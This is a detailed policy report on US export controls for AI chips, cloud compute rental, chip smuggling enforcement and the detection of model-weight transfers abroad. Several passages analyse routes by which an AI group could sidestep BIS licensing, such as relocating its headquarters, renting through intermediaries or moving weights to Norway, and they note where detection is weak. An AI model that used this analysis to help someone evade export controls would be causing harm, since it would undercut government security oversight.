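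BIS reviews licence applications for the five added countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). An exclusion covers buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the exclusion depends on monthly reports. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports, and that will often be the supplier rather than the laboratory that ordered them.

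The table shows how the rules apply to an ordinary order of 3A090.a chips. A separate control on data centres that serve Chinese customers can require a licence in any of these countries.

| Destination | Buyer with a US headquarters or ultimate parent | Buyer from the destination or another friendly country | Buyer with a headquarters or parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most allies, such as Switzerland, Norway and Japan | No licence | No licence | Licence |
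| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | No licence, with monthly reports | Licence | Licence |
| UAE, under the July 2026 rule | No licence if on the approved list | No licence if on the approved list | Licence |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| D:5 countries, such as China and Russia | Licence | Licence | Licence |

American ownership therefore matters much more in Malaysia than in Saudi Arabia, where US companies also need a licence. In the UAE, a US company needs a licence unless BIS has put it on the list. Anthropic could have chips delivered to Kuala Lumpur without a licence, but would need a licence or an approval for Abu Dhabi.

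The wording of the five-country exclusion is somewhat ambiguous. As Morrison Foerster and EconoTimes describe it, the US company can be either the "ultimate consignee", who receives the chips, or the "end user". A Malaysian data-centre owner might therefore qualify when it takes delivery of servers for an American laboratory, because the laboratory is headquartered in the US. Under the same literal reading, an American middleman could receive chips for a Malaysian user, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. BIS is unlikely to accept the middleman arrangement, and it has asked for public comments until January 2027.

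The list of countries to which chip exports need a licence can change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. It presented these penalties as a response to evasion of the China controls. But the power to add a country could also be useful against a government that took in an American laboratory despite US objections, if officials could connect the move to a national security or foreign policy concern.

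Such a change can take effect quickly. BIS made the November rule public on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. Shipments already on their way got a conditional 30-day grace period. A company that had ordered servers for Singapore but had not yet shipped them could have needed a licence by the end of that week.

The decision may also come from outside BIS. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that before. A group trying to predict how the United States would treat the country it moves to would have to consider the White House's view of that country as well as the published criteria.

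The affected governments have reacted cautiously. Singapore's ministries said they were discussing the rule with US officials and looking for ways to give trusted companies access to chips. Malaysia noted that since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance US AI chips leaving or passing through the country. A group that set up in Malaysia and later wanted to move its servers abroad might therefore need permission from both the Malaysian and US governments.

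### The same order from two companies

Suppose an American laboratory headquartered in San Francisco wants 10,000 H100s, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 158 million, for a data centre in Malaysia. Former engineers from the laboratory have founded a company in Kuala Lumpur that wants the same number of chips for a building next to that data centre. Neither company has Chinese customers or owners.

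The laboratory's supplier can ship the chips without a licence if it files the monthly reports, but the new company's supplier has to apply for one and wait. Under case-by-case review, officials can ask who is behind the company, where its model came from and why its founders left. They could refuse the licence because of the answers, or take so long that the company runs out of money.

The exclusion depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on the nationality of the people who run it. It would therefore cover a company that three Americans run from Kuala Lumpur, but not one that a Malaysian entrepreneur runs from Texas. The Americans could set up a parent company in Delaware, but a registered address would be weak evidence of a headquarters if everyone who made decisions was in Malaysia.

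Neither company needs a licence if it wants the chips for Switzerland instead. The new company can move its headquarters to Zurich and order 10,000 or 100,000 H100s on the same terms as the laboratory, provided it has enough money and a supplier willing to sell to it. BIS does not require the monthly reports that apply in the five countries.

The comparison looks different under each version of the rules:

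| Order of 10,000 H100s | January 2025 rule, as written | May 2025 to November 2026, as enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory, for Malaysia | Universal approval within the 7 percent limit, or a licence | No licence | No licence, with monthly reports |
| New company in Kuala Lumpur, for Malaysia | Licence within the national quota, or national approval | No licence | Licence, reviewed case by case |
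| US laboratory, for Switzerland | Universal approval within the 7 percent limit, or a licence | No licence | No licence |
| New company in Zurich, for Switzerland | Licence within the national quota, or national approval | No licence | No licence |

Under the January 2025 rule, the laboratory would have needed the equivalent of about 143,000 H100s in total for 10,000 of them to fall within the 7 percent limit. The new company's order would have used a fifth of either country's basic quota. BIS would have reviewed both companies' plans in some form before any chips arrived, but it now does so only for the new company in Malaysia.

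Investors can also affect whether a company needs a licence. If a Chinese company became the new company's ultimate parent, the new company would need a licence for chips in Zurich as well. An investor from Abu Dhabi would not trigger this requirement, since the UAE is not in D:5. BIS wrote in July that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, for chips going to the UAE.

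The laboratory could also build a data centre in Malaysia under the exclusion while it is still American, fill it with chips, and then move its headquarters and ultimate parent to Zurich. Its later orders for Malaysia would need a licence. BIS would have difficulty with the chips already there, because it would have to argue that they had a new end user, as it would with weights held by a subsidiary that changes owners.

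The monthly reports would at least show BIS that an American company was building up a large stock of chips in Malaysia, and officials could send the company an is-informed letter before the next shipment. BIS would get no such reports about a laboratory that was building in Switzerland.

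## Renting and using computing power across borders

A company that cannot or would rather not buy chips abroad can rent them. A cloud company installs the chips in its own data centre, and a customer in another country sends data and instructions over the internet and gets the results back. The customer can train or run a large model this way without owning any chips, and no chip has to cross a border when the rental begins.

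Chinese companies already rent advanced chips in other countries on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Neither company could have bought those chips without a US licence, but both could lawfully rent them at the time. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill in Congress, cites reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026.

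BIS has more power over rentals from foreign data centres than from American ones, because it can attach conditions to chips before they leave the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Oregon, it exports nothing, so BIS has no export to attach conditions to, even if all the company's customers are foreign.

### The cloud opinions

BIS set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions from companies. In the earliest, BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

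Under the opinion, a provider that also sent a customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions was still making an ordinary export. US persons also still needed a licence for a cloud service that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

BIS also decided that when a foreign customer takes the results of a computation out of the United States, the provider would not normally be the exporter. The customer could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. This mattered little when the result was a weather forecast, but today it could be the weights of a new model. BIS was not thinking about model weights in 2009, and it would probably resist the conclusion that nobody had exported them.

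According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS decided in a second opinion in 2011 that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, again because the provider is not the exporter.

The *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dealt with customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, but said there might be an export of technology and did not explain when. In January 2025 BIS recommended remote access as a way to let foreigners benefit from the most advanced models with less risk than giving them the weights. The Commerce Department's claim in June 2026 that access to two Anthropic models needed an export licence is hard to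 reconcile with either position.

Latham & Watkins cautions that each of the three BIS opinions depends on its own facts and addresses the duties of providers, not those of their customers.

### Warnings to cloud companies in 2025

BIS knew these opinions left a gap. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, an article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin in the National Law Review, reports that BIS expressed concern in October 2023 that China could rent the equivalent of a supercomputer.

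BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (January 2025) tried to deal with part of the problem. It addressed cloud providers that helped train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 favoured allies. BIS warned of a "substantial risk" that the weights would be exported without a required licence and that the provider would have helped break the law. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

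According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS aimed the warning at American providers serving the US subsidiaries of foreign companies. A provider could go ahead if it asked whether the service would lead to an illegal export and got a credible "no", so the wording is milder than the presumption of an illegal export that Sheppard Mullin describes.

Companies that received chips under the licence exception for favoured countries faced a stricter limit. They had to agree not to rent those chips to customers from outside those countries for training models of that size, unless BIS gave permission. Under these rules, which BIS never enforced, a Norwegian cloud company could have rented such chips for this training to an American laboratory that had moved its headquarters to Dublin, but would have needed permission to rent them to one that had moved to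 Zurich.

When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it issued a narrower policy on training models for China. BIS (2025) warned that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud company if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

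The policy also covered cloud companies that already had their chips. BIS said that taking on such a customer could count as an in-country transfer, because the end use had changed even though the chips had not moved. But the policy did not require a licence for most commercial training. A supplier that knew INF Tech was only training a model for financial analysis, for example, would not have needed one.

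### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could require a licence for remote access itself. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a Senate version from December 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 November, still describes the bill only as passed by the House. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

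The two versions would affect a private group very differently:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what means | Any network connection | Renting basic computing infrastructure |
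| A Swiss company renting chips in Oregon | Could need a licence | Outside the bill |

Before anyone needed a licence under the House version, the Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and BIS would have to write regulations. But the power would be broad. If American engineers set up a company in Zurich, the company would be a foreign person even though the engineers are not. BIS could control the company's access to servers in Oregon and Nvidia chips in Norway, because both are subject to the EAR.

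IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow because a Chinese company could train its model on a managed service, where the provider runs the software as well as the servers. It also points out that the House version appears to cover finished software that customers use online. That would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. BIS currently has to find that authority in rules written for other purposes.

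Supporters of controls on renting argue that it makes no sense to bar a company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. Tan sets out several objections. Washington could use such a control only once as a bargaining threat, and China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. Foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid checking their customers. American intelligence agencies might also no longer be able to see what Chinese developers are doing on American cloud services.

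One of the bill's Senate sponsors said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when a foreign company trains a model remotely. That was overstated for data centres abroad, since BIS could always have put conditions on the chips they imported. BIS used that power in November 2026 without waiting for Congress.

### The November 2026 control

Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies or others from Macau or Country Group D:5. It does not make renting computing power an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it.

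Suppose a supplier in Taiwan is about to send Nvidia servers to a cloud company in Norway.

The supplier needs a licence if it knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will go into such a data centre. As elsewhere in the EAR, being aware that this is highly probable counts as "knowledge". The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

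The control covers computing provided "to or for" a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba therefore counts as Chinese, but a company that Chinese citizens run from Singapore does not, unless it has a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The control also covers indirect access, so Alibaba's subsidiary could not avoid it by renting through a Norwegian middleman.

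The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. TPP is the measure of computing power that BIS uses for chips. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. So a cloud company cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across three linked data centres in Oslo.

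It's less clear whether separate Chinese customers count together towards the limit. The Bureau refers to computing power for "an entity" in its introduction, while Morrison Foerster describes the total as covering service to "companies". On the second reading, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together take the Norwegian data centre over the limit.

**Exempt uses.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. But a company like ByteDance could use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

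A company may need a licence after its servers have arrived. Suppose all of the Norwegian company's customers are European at first, and Alibaba's subsidiary becomes a customer a year later. The Norwegian company itself must get a licence before its service to the subsidiary exceeds the limit, because BIS treats the new use as a transfer. This applies even if the company bought its servers second-hand and had no part in the original export.

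BIS reviews applications case by case. It also removed the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with little US content, so a German-built server containing covered US chips is still subject to section 744.24.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Tan reports that many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved computing for five to seven years, so some operators may have to choose between honouring a long contract and receiving more chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that, as recently as May, BIS had told legitimate operators that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. Morrison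 Foerster thinks some of BIS's current statements about the legality of earlier deployments could be challenged.

The control still does not seem to cover chips that an American cloud company buys and uses at home, because an in-country transfer means a change within a foreign country. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. He thinks this is probably already happening, but that Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

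### How much computing the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

To estimate what 760 H100s could train, assume that they use 16-bit numbers, at which each chip's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume 40 percent of it. Assume also that the chips run without interruption for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

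760 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a fortieth of 10^26, the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach that threshold, or about half as long if they trained with 8-bit numbers at the same 40 percent utilization.

BIS therefore set the limit well below what a company needs to train a frontier model from scratch, which lets it review much smaller projects. In about four months, 760 H100s could train a distilled model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens. They could also run a model with 10^12 active parameters, which needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. At a tenth of their peak speed, the chips could produce roughly 38,000 tokens a second, enough to write 750 answers at once at 50 tokens a second each.

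It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. At Nvidia's published speeds, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would reach it. Tencent's 15,000 would be 45 times the limit. On the same assumptions as before, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 86 days. Tan records the objection that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a new frontier model, but that objection doesn't apply to Tencent's 15,000.

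TPP measures the speed of chips, not the total work they do. As the law firms describe the rule, a customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, but one that rents 700 for three years does not, although it could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could also rent 700 from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to use them together for one training run, but could easily run separate copies of a finished model on them.

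### What a private group can still rent

Section 744.24 does not apply to a group whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in the United States, Switzerland or Norway. The rule does not limit how many chips such a group can rent, whether 760 H100s or 76,000, and does not require anyone to report the group as a customer.

Renting also weakens the licence requirement for the five countries that BIS singled out in November. A company founded in Kuala Lumpur by former American engineers needs a licence to buy 10,000 H100s for Malaysia. But an American cloud company can install the same chips nearby without a licence, as long as its supplier files monthly reports, and then rent them to the new company. The new company could use them to perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

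That arrangement carries some risk. If the American owner bought the servers for this one customer and let it control the whole building, BIS could argue that the customer was the real end user and that the supplier had needed a licence. An ordinary cloud contract would be much safer, because BIS has treated renting computing power as a service since 2009.

The group's choice of country also affects who has authority over the model it trains:

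| Where the group rents chips | Licence to rent | Are the new weights subject to the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes, because they are of US origin |
| Norway or Switzerland | None | Generally not, if the group uses no controlled US technology |
| Malaysia | None for chips already there | Generally not, on the same condition |

A group that already has an ordinary closed model can currently upload its weights to a rented server in Norway and run the model there without applying to BIS for a licence.

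The group could lose these freedoms by moving its headquarters or taking on certain customers. If it moved its headquarters to Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China, any data centre providing it with more than 12,000,000 TPP would need a licence. A data centre could also need a licence if the group stayed in Zurich but used rented chips to train a model for Alibaba, because the data centre would then be providing computing power "for" a Chinese company. BIS might also apply the rule if Alibaba only used the group's finished model, provided that this took enough computing power, since BIS wants to control running models as well as training them.

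Renting could also help a group on BIS's Entity List. Suppliers would need a licence to send the group chips, but by the reasoning of the 2009 opinion, a cloud company could still let it use chips already in place, because the company would be providing a service. The company would need a licence to send the group software that is subject to the EAR.

However, the group would depend on its cloud provider, which can end a contract or switch off a server much faster than anyone can seize a building full of chips in a foreign country. BIS could put pressure on the provider even without legal authority over the rental. It could send an is-informed letter requiring a licence for the provider's next shipment of chips, and a provider that expects to keep buying from Nvidia might drop the group as a customer.

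## How violations are detected and punished

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish only the violations it detects, and it is far more likely to detect those involving chips than those involving model weights.

Few companies design advanced chips, and even fewer factories can make them. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s fill 1,250 standard servers, which together weigh about 160 tonnes and draw up to 13 megawatts. The seller records each order, and a company exporting the servers from the United States normally has to file the details with the government.

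A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes.

The filing requirement for shipments does not cover electronic transmissions. Even with chips, which are physically shipped, BIS has missed many violations.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024. Its median estimate was around 140,000, but the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggling would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

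Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a larger total through the end of 2025, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled. For one, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, but it considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. If the genuine known cases came to 150,000 H100-equivalents, for example, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million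 at 10 percent and fewer than 190,000 at 80 percent.

For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

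The two results are close, but they support each other and the earlier study less than they seem to. Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Prosecutors have proved only part of the Super Micro case and have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

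Epoch AI counted only chips physically smuggled into China. It left out chips that Chinese companies use abroad, including any that American firms sold openly to those companies' foreign subsidiaries while the rules were unclear. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief by a think tank that favours strict controls, argues that such sales may have gone on for more than a year. However, BIS's guidance of May 2026 doesn't show how many took place.

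### Prosecutions for chip smuggling

In November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said the current administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a former general manager of its Taiwan business, and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors specifically traced only $510 million worth to China in the indictment, although they also alleged that most of the servers went there.

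The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The former manager lives in Taiwan, and US authorities have not arrested him. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

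A smaller case in Texas has produced more admissions. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* reports that the scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reports that two other men charged in the investigation pleaded not guilty, and that on the day prosecutors announced the case, the government said it would allow sales of many of the same chips to China.

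Other cases are smaller still. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI counts 400 older A100s in that case. A later indictment accuses three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand (Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*). EconoTimes notes that a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five cases it examined.

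These cases took a long time to build. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before they charged anyone. Inspections did not reliably speed up the process. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China.

Other governments can also bring cases. EconoTimes reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced Nvidia servers had entered China. An American group that moved to a friendly country could not count on staying hidden, but the host government would have to want to investigate it. Taiwan has its own reasons for keeping chips out of China, whereas Norway has no obvious reason to act against an American laboratory that moves there and obeys Norwegian law.

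### Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that used to be one of Nvidia's larger customers, of passing chips to China. A scandal over personal ties between Megaspeed's former chief executive and the head of Nvidia made the case prominent in autumn 2026, but the investigation began much earlier.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed in November 2026 that Justice was leading a criminal investigation, but announced no charges.

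The main public evidence against Megaspeed is that about 50,000 of the Nvidia chips it imported are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, while Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. This gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

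Megaspeed denies breaking any rules and says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected its operations and confirmed that there was no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has said that the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations connected with server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

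On 23 November 2026 BIS placed Megaspeed and six companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. If a supplier applies for a licence to send them anything, BIS will deny it by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any diversion had occurred.

BIS can therefore restrict a company long before prosecutors could convict it, but it waited 17 months after its inspection to blacklist Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm* that four departments had wanted the listing for months and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly identified Commerce as the department responsible for it. Whether a private group would benefit from a similar delay might depend on its relations with Commerce.

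Nvidia acted much sooner than BIS. The listing still matters, because listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already have, as Stanciuc points out.

### Staff, inspections and penalties

BIS is a small agency for the range of goods it oversees. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of $191 million, fewer than 600 staff, and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. It reports a major increase in enforcement staff in 2026.

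According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. In these checks, officials visit a buyer to see whether it is genuine and still has the goods. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. If there were still a dozen such officers, each did roughly 135 checks in the year, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. Only 54 checks took place before the goods shipped.

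BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions that year, but few concerned anything like AI. Others involved firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a heroin conspiracy. BIS reports that total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large settlements can account for much of such an increase. The chip-design software maker Cadence alone paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties.

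BIS has so few inspectors that it depends on sellers to check their own customers. The checks it recommends for advanced chips include finding out who owns the customer, visiting its data centre and getting a signed statement of how it will use the chips, according to Morrison Foerster. One warning sign is a customer that never bought such chips before October 2022. A new company in Zurich run by former American engineers would fit that description, but the seller would be looking for a Chinese owner and would probably ship the order if it found none.

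Some companies also report their own violations. The German manufacturer Bosch disclosed that two subsidiaries had supplied Huawei without the required licences, and in June 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department declined to prosecute. Self-reporting makes sense for a company that wants to keep doing business with the United States, but a group leaving for good has much less to gain from it.

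The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) provides three main kinds of penalty:

- **Criminal.** A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million.
- **Civil.** BIS can impose a fine of $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It does not have to prove intent.
- **Loss of export privileges.** BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in exports of items subject to the EAR and bars others from exporting such items to them.

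Fines work better for chips than for weights. If a company illegally exported $300 million worth of H100s, BIS could fine it up to twice the value of the chips, or $600 million. If it copied its own weights to its own server in another country, there would be no sale price to double. BIS could try to base the fine on what the model cost to train, but the company could reasonably argue that the transaction was worth nothing. That would leave the fixed maximum, now somewhat under $400,000, which would mean little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

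A denial order would do more damage, especially to a group that had already moved, because it would cut off new American chips. BIS can also issue a temporary order, without warning and for up to 180 days, to prevent an imminent violation. This is one of the few penalties BIS could impose before a transfer. But it would need evidence that someone was about to break a rule, and at present a laboratory can generally send closed weights to Norway lawfully.

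Prison is a real threat to people who stay in the United States or plan to return. To imprison anyone else, the US government needs another country to hand them over. Extradition treaties often require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and sending a file to Norway without an American licence may not be a crime there.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS responded to diversion in November 2026 partly by requiring licences for advanced chips going to five more countries. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have a technical mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening enforcement.

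Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three methods the bill would allow: inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips.

The signals work by measuring delay. A computer at a known location sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

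maximum distance ≈ delay × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can also cause a delay. The method also depends on the chip keeping a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America has only Foster's account, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's support for the bill may bias his account, but Nvidia would have had little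 reason to exaggerate its abilities to him.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, finds two weaknesses in the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Commerce would also have up to a year to introduce the first requirements. Both points follow from the text Rehman quotes, though Commerce could choose surprise inspections and act sooner.

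The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding a group of chip bills, probably including this one, to the defence bill.

A location check can show that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, but not who is renting it or what model is running on it. A chip in Malaysia would therefore pass even if a Chinese company was using it illegally. An American laboratory's chips in Norway would pass too, because the check is meant to find chips in countries such as China. If Commerce received all the results, though, officials might notice a laboratory building up a large cluster in Norway and ask why.

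### How a transfer of weights would come to light

If insiders took a model without permission, their employer would be most likely to notice. A careful company records who opens its weight files, limits how many people can copy them and watches for large transfers out of its network. Two terabytes of weights is a lot of data compared with what a model sends its users. At about four bytes a token, a million users each receiving 50 tokens a second would take nearly three hours to receive that much between them.

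Laboratories copy weights for ordinary reasons, such as making backups or serving customers from another data centre, so security staff may not recognise an improper copy. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began taking confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022, and Google did not discover this until late 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files he took were not weights, and prosecutors did not need export controls to bring the case.

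Internal security is much less useful if the company's leaders are moving the model, because the transfer will appear in the records as an approved one to the company's own site. BIS would then probably have to learn of it from an employee. Moving a frontier laboratory takes many people, including engineers to set up the new servers, lawyers to form the new company and staff to relocate, and any of them could call BIS. If the transfer was lawful, they would have no violation to report, but a warning might still give BIS time to send an is-informed letter.

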